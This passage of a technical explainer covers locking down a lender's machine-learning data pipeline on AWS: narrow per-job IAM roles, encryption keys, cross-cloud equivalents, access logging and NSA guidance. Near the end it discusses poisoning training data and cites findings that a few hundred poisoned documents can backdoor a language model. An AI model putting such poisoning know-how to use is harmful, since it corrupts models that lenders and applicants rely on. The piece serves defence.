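        "ec2:DescribeSecurityGroups",
        "ec2:DescribeNetworkInterfaces",
        "ec2:CreateNetworkInterface",
        "ec2:DeleteNetworkInterface",
        "ec2:CreateNetworkInterfacePermission",
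        "ec2:DeleteNetworkInterfacePermission"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

Each `Sid` is a label for human readers and has no effect on access.

`ListInputs` lets the job list file names. Its resource is the whole bucket, but its condition limits which names the job can list. S3 denies requests to list the whole bucket or anything under `models`.

`ReadInputs` lets the job read the approved data, the training scripts and, after an interruption, the checkpoints. It covers only the current version of each file, because S3 has a separate action for reading older versions.

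`WriteCheckpoints` is the only statement that lets the job change a file. The lender sets the job's output location to a folder under `checkpoints`, so the finished model is also saved there until release. AWS's narrowed example for training jobs is less strict because a single statement allows both reading and writing in the input and output locations. A training job using that example could still overwrite its own training data.

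`OwnBucketsOnly` checks who owns the bucket. The other statements identify it only by its name, `lender-ml`, and if the lender deleted the bucket, a stranger might be able to register the same name. The job would then read the stranger's data and upload its model to them. The deny makes S3 refuse any request to a bucket outside the lender's account, including one an intruder sets up to receive stolen files. It also stops the job from reading public datasets in other people's buckets, so the lender has to bring those in through the ingestion role.

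The `UseDataKey` statement lets the job use the lender's encryption key. AWS's *Why can't I upload a large file to Amazon S3* explains that an upload in parts needs both of the statement's actions, because S3 must decrypt the parts before joining them. AWS says a job that names a key in its own output settings also needs `kms:Encrypt`.

`WriteLogs` covers only training job logs. AWS's example for an ordinary training job allows the same actions on every log in the account, but its example for tuning jobs has the same limit as `WriteLogs`.

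`FetchContainer` lets SageMaker download the packaged training program from one repository. AWS's examples include no narrower version of the two actions in `MetricsAndLogin`, which record measurements and sign in to the repository service.

`JoinNetwork` contains the nine actions that AWS lists for a job in a private network. AWS warns against narrowing these permissions for processing jobs, such as the lender's cleaning job, because SageMaker's checks at the start of the job would fail.

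The role cannot delete files, change the bucket's policy, edit lifecycle rules or pass a role to another job. The lender must attach this policy instead of the ready-made AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, not alongside it, because permissions from several policies add up. According to AWS, that ready-made policy lets its holder list the files in every bucket in the account.

### Limits around the whole organisation

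Restricting one role doesn't restrict the other identities in the account, which may have broad policies of their own. The lender needs a deny statement in the bucket policy that blocks every principal except the four roles, the engineers who maintain the scripts and a few administrators. It can also set limits outside the bucket, which will still apply if someone makes a mistake in the bucket policy.

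Since November 2025, an organisation with several AWS accounts has been able to turn on Block Public Access for all of them with a single policy, at no extra charge (AWS, *Amazon S3 Block Public Access now supports organization-level enforcement*, 2025). AWS's *Amazon S3 policies* explains that this policy overrides the accounts' own settings and that new accounts inherit it. An account administrator can't turn it off. If somebody detaches the policy, each account returns to its previous settings. The policy controls all four parts of Block Public Access together, so an organisation can't enforce only some of them.

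AWS suggests putting intentionally public buckets in separate accounts that the policy doesn't cover. The policy can also return control to the accounts. Even then, a bucket with its own Block Public Access setting stays protected because, according to AWS, S3 refuses a request that violates the setting at any level.

Blocking public access doesn't stop a named outsider whom the bucket policy admits, or a thief with stolen keys. The lender can add two deny rules to the policy to stop both. The first refuses principals outside the lender's organisation, and the second refuses requests from outside its private network. The second rule means that the training role's temporary keys won't work if a thief copies them to a laptop, and that leaked signed links won't work outside the network. This rule needs careful setup, because some AWS services make requests from AWS's own network and need exceptions,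 and an error can stop the pipeline or lock out staff who work from home.

Neither condition stops code that runs inside the training job, because its requests come from the right role and the right network. SageMaker's network isolation setting cuts the training program off from the network and withholds the role's credentials from it, while SageMaker copies the files in and out. A tampered training script could still hide loan records in the model archive that SageMaker uploads, but the thief would also need a way to read `checkpoints` to retrieve them.

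Another condition covers AWS services that work for many customers. Suppose the lender lets CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, save its records in a bucket. CloudTrail uses the same service identity for every customer, so if the bucket's policy admits the service without conditions, a stranger who knows the bucket's name could have CloudTrail deliver their own records there. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. A condition that accepts the service's requests only when they come from the lender's account prevents it. AWS's standard trust policy for SageMaker roles has no such condition, but the lender can add one. AWS recommends the same kind of condition for encryption keys that its services use.

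### Encryption keys with their own policy

S3 has encrypted every new file automatically since 5 January 2023, but this doesn't restrict anyone who has permission to read the file. S3 decrypts the file before sending it, and AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption* says that a permitted reader will notice no difference. The encryption protects against someone who gets hold of the disks in AWS's data centres. An intruder using the lender's shared role, or anyone with a signed link, would receive the loan records in plain text.

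A customer-managed key in AWS's key service adds a second check because the key has its own access policy. AWS points out that if the team that runs the bucket gives the wrong people access, their requests still fail as long as a separate team runs the key and hasn't given them access to it. This check helps little if the same people manage both.

The key has to be one the customer created. S3 can also use a key that AWS manages for the customer, but AWS says the customer can't change that key's policy, so the customer can't use it to exclude anyone.

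The lender could create one key for `data` and `checkpoints` and another for `models`. The serving role would get only the second key, so it couldn't read the loan records even if someone later gave it access to the whole bucket by mistake. A bucket has only one default key, so the release job would have to name the second key each time it copied a model.

Changing the default key affects only new uploads. The lender's existing records would keep their old encryption, so anyone with read permission could still open them until the lender copied each file over itself with the new key. AWS has a service that does this in bulk.

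Encryption keys do much less to prevent alteration. An uploader can choose different encryption for each file, so someone with write permission but no access to the key could replace `train-02.csv` with a version that uses S3's ordinary encryption, and the training job would read it without error. To prevent this, the lender needs a rule that blocks uploads encrypted with any other key. Deleting a file requires no key. Whoever manages the key also gains new power over the lender, since disabling it makes every file encrypted with it unreadable.

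### Equivalents on Google Cloud and Azure

The four roles carry over to the other two large providers, though some of the pieces work differently.

| Limit | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Access to one prefix | A condition on the file's name, or a managed folder with its own grants | A separate container for each purpose, or a condition on the file's path |
| Adding files without replacing any | The ready-made role Storage Object Creator | A custom role that can add files but not write over or delete them |
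| No public access anywhere | An organisation policy that enforces public access prevention | An Azure Policy rule against anonymous access |
| Requests only from known networks | VPC Service Controls, a boundary around a group of projects | The storage account's firewall and private endpoints |

Customers can also use their own encryption keys on both services, but this doesn't restrict individual readers. The storage service has permission to use the key and decrypts files for anyone allowed to read them. Disabling the key cuts off everyone at once, which helps in an emergency, but it can't block only the reader whom a policy shouldn't have allowed.

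Signed links are safest when they expire quickly. S3's and Google's current signed links last at most seven days. On Azure, a user can sign a link with a temporary key tied to their own identity. That key also lasts at most seven days, and an administrator can revoke it. A link signed with the storage account's permanent key has no maximum lifetime. The token in Microsoft's GitHub leak was signed this way and was valid until 2051.

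The owner of an Azure storage account can turn off access with account keys, which also disables every link signed with those keys. Some older tools work only with account keys, so the owner should check the account's logs for them first. Google's closest equivalent to an account key is a downloadable key for a service account, and an organisation can set a policy that forbids employees to create new ones.

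### What an attacker gains from each role

Under the old arrangement it made no difference which of the lender's jobs an intruder took over.

| What the intruder takes over | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The cleaning job | Full control of the bucket | Reads new loan records and adds false ones, but can't change or delete existing files |
| The training job | Full control of the bucket | Copies all the approved records and every checkpoint, and can overwrite checkpoints, including models awaiting release |
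| The release job | Full control of the bucket | Copies new records and checkpoints, and can add a dataset or a model as if staff had approved it |
| The model server | Full control of the bucket | Copies the approved models and sees incoming applications |

The difference is greatest for the model server, which is the most exposed of the four because it answers requests all day. The release role is now the most dangerous, so the lender should run only a short copying script under it. The server's settings should also name the exact model to load, so that it never uses an extra model in `models`.

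The new roles would also limit a ransom attack like Codefinger's, which overwrote files with encrypted versions. Only the training role can overwrite files, and it can overwrite only checkpoints. The lender would lose an unfinished training run and perhaps an unreleased model, but it could redo the training for both.

### What the four roles cannot prevent

The ingestion role has to add data, so whoever controls it can still add false data. In the earlier example, relabelling 600 approvals lowered the district's approval rate from 60% to 30%. An intruder who can only add rows would need to invent 2,000 refusals for the same effect, which would leave a trace by doubling the district's row count.

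Approving the data in batches makes such additions easier to find. If 600 of the 3,000 new rows in one month are invented, an employee who compares 20 random rows with the loan database has about a 1% chance of missing all the false ones. The earlier check on the whole dataset needed a sample of 500. Comparing rows with the database can't reveal false decisions that an employee entered in the database itself.

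The training role has to read the whole approved dataset, and no policy can allow reads for training while blocking reads for theft. The lender can make stolen records less valuable by having the export job leave out fields the model doesn't use. A loan model needs incomes and debts but not names or addresses.

An intruder with administrator rights, like the one Sysdig observed, could change the policies and give themselves all four roles. A service control policy can stop everyone in the account, including administrators, from editing the bucket's policy unless they use one particular role, and the lender can require a second person's approval for that role. The people who run the organisation's main account could still change the service control policy, but there are fewer of them, and they don't need to open notebooks or run other people's models from that account.

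The new rules also make exploratory work harder. An analyst who wonders whether applicants' payment histories would improve the model doesn't know in advance which files she will need, so she may have to request access for each idea. If that takes a week, people will keep private copies on their laptops or ask for an asterisk in the policy, which is how the lender's trouble started. It is better to give analysts a separate account for experiments, with a copy of the data stripped of personal details and broad rights inside that account only. Nothing in that account should feed directly into `data/approved` or `models`.

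Narrow roles also cause failures. A job that lacks one permission may run for hours and then fail when it tries to save its result. A trial run on a few rows, with the same role and settings, reveals most of these errors within minutes.

### Finding permissions that nobody uses

The lender can write the four policies from scratch because its pipeline is small, but a company with hundreds of old roles has to find out what each one does. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer reports roles, keys and permissions that nobody has used for a chosen period, and Google Cloud's recommender suggests roles with fewer permissions based on past use.

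These reports are most useful for finding permissions that a role never uses. They may show that the shared role reads files, but not that the model server needs only files under `models`. To learn that, the lender has to compare its policies with a log of the files each job opened.

Past use can also be a misleading guide to which permissions are needed. The training job reads its checkpoints only after an interruption, so after 90 days without one, that permission would look unnecessary. If it were removed, the next interrupted run would fail to resume. Yearly jobs have the same problem. Removing a permission for a trial period and keeping the old policy on file is safer than deleting it permanently after one report.

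### Recording who reads and changes files

By default, AWS CloudTrail logs management events, such as the creation of a role or a change to a bucket's policy, and customers can search the last 90 days of these free of charge. Opening, uploading or deleting a file is a data event, which CloudTrail doesn't log unless the customer turns this on, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. With the default settings, the lender could see that somebody had changed its bucket policy last week but not that somebody had copied the loan records.

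AWS's *WKLD.07*, part of its security guidance, advises customers to log data events for every bucket with sensitive or business-critical data, and the lender's bucket has both. Azure and Google Cloud also leave most file-access logging off until the customer turns it on.

AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events, with storage and analysis extra. A pipeline like the lender's, with perhaps 30,000 file requests a month, would pay three cents. Costs rise with the number of files rather than their size:

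| Workload | Data events | Logging charge |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's pipeline for a month | 30,000 | $0.03 |
| One pass over 10 million separate images | 10 million | $10 |
| Twenty passes that fetch each image again every time | 200 million | $200 |
| One pass over the same images packed into 10,000 archives | 10,000 | $0.01 |

For another $0.03 per 100,000 events, CloudTrail produces summaries every five minutes that show how often programs opened files and how many requests failed. That would add $60 to the $200 in the table.

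Customers can save money by logging only some events, such as writes, or only certain files. Excluding the training job's reads would remove most of the log volume, but a thief using the training role could then read every approved record without leaving a trace in the log. Packing small files into archives saves more money while hiding less activity, although the log then shows only which archive someone opened.

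The lender can set alerts on the log because CloudTrail sends the events it records to EventBridge, an AWS service that triggers actions. Each role now has one task, so the alert rules can be simple. One rule flags any write to `data/approved` by anyone except the release role, and another flags any read by the training role when no training job is running. Neither rule would have worked under the shared role, because every job used the same role for everything. The log should be kept in a separate account, where an intruder in the lender's main account can't delete it.

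### Official guidance on AI data

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published non-binding guidance on protecting training data, written with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the guidance is for federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

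The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) covers access control in a single paragraph, together with sorting data by sensitivity. The guidance doesn't discuss execution roles or how to divide a pipeline among them, so the lender couldn't derive its four roles from it. The paragraph does recommend that organisations generally protect an AI system's output at the same level as its input. If the lender extended this rule to its models, `checkpoints` and `models` would need the same protection as the loan records.

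The guidance goes further on unnoticed changes, recommending that organisations protect data against insiders and intruders from the moment it arrives and, where feasible, keep it in a signed database that allows only additions. Each lasting change becomes a new entry signed by the person who made it. Before each training run, the team should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database. The lender's ingestion role is a simpler version of this. S3 prevents overwriting, but the log records only that a job uploaded the file, whereas a signature would identify the person responsible. According to the guidance, owners may still have to delete old material, as the lender would if an applicant had a right to erasure.

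Two pieces of the guidance's advice on poisoning look weaker given the examples and experiments described earlier. One is to treat abrupt changes in a model's performance as a sign of an attack and gradual ones as ordinary drift. Refusing every applicant from the small district lowered the lender's overall accuracy by only 0.8 points, which hardly looks abrupt. The other is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues later found that for backdoors the amount of clean data made little difference. The guidance limits this advice to cases with few poisoned examples, but 250 poisoned documents is still a small number.

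### Whether narrower permissions have measurably reduced harm

Neither the joint guidance nor AWS's documentation measures how much damage narrower permissions prevent. The closest evidence is that only about 27% of the working AWS keys Ayrey found leaked in public datasets could list the account's buckets. With the other keys, a thief would have needed to know a bucket's name to try opening it. Ayrey's count doesn't show whether the owners had narrowed those keys on purpose, or whether some of them could have opened a bucket whose name the thief knew.

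In Unit 42's experiment on Vertex AI, the researchers took over an account whose read-only permissions prevented sabotage but not theft. This is only one case. To learn how often such limits matter in practice, someone would have to compare incidents at companies with narrow roles and companies with broad ones. Companies with broad roles would be less likely to notice a theft, though, because it is harder to spot in a log where every job uses the same role.
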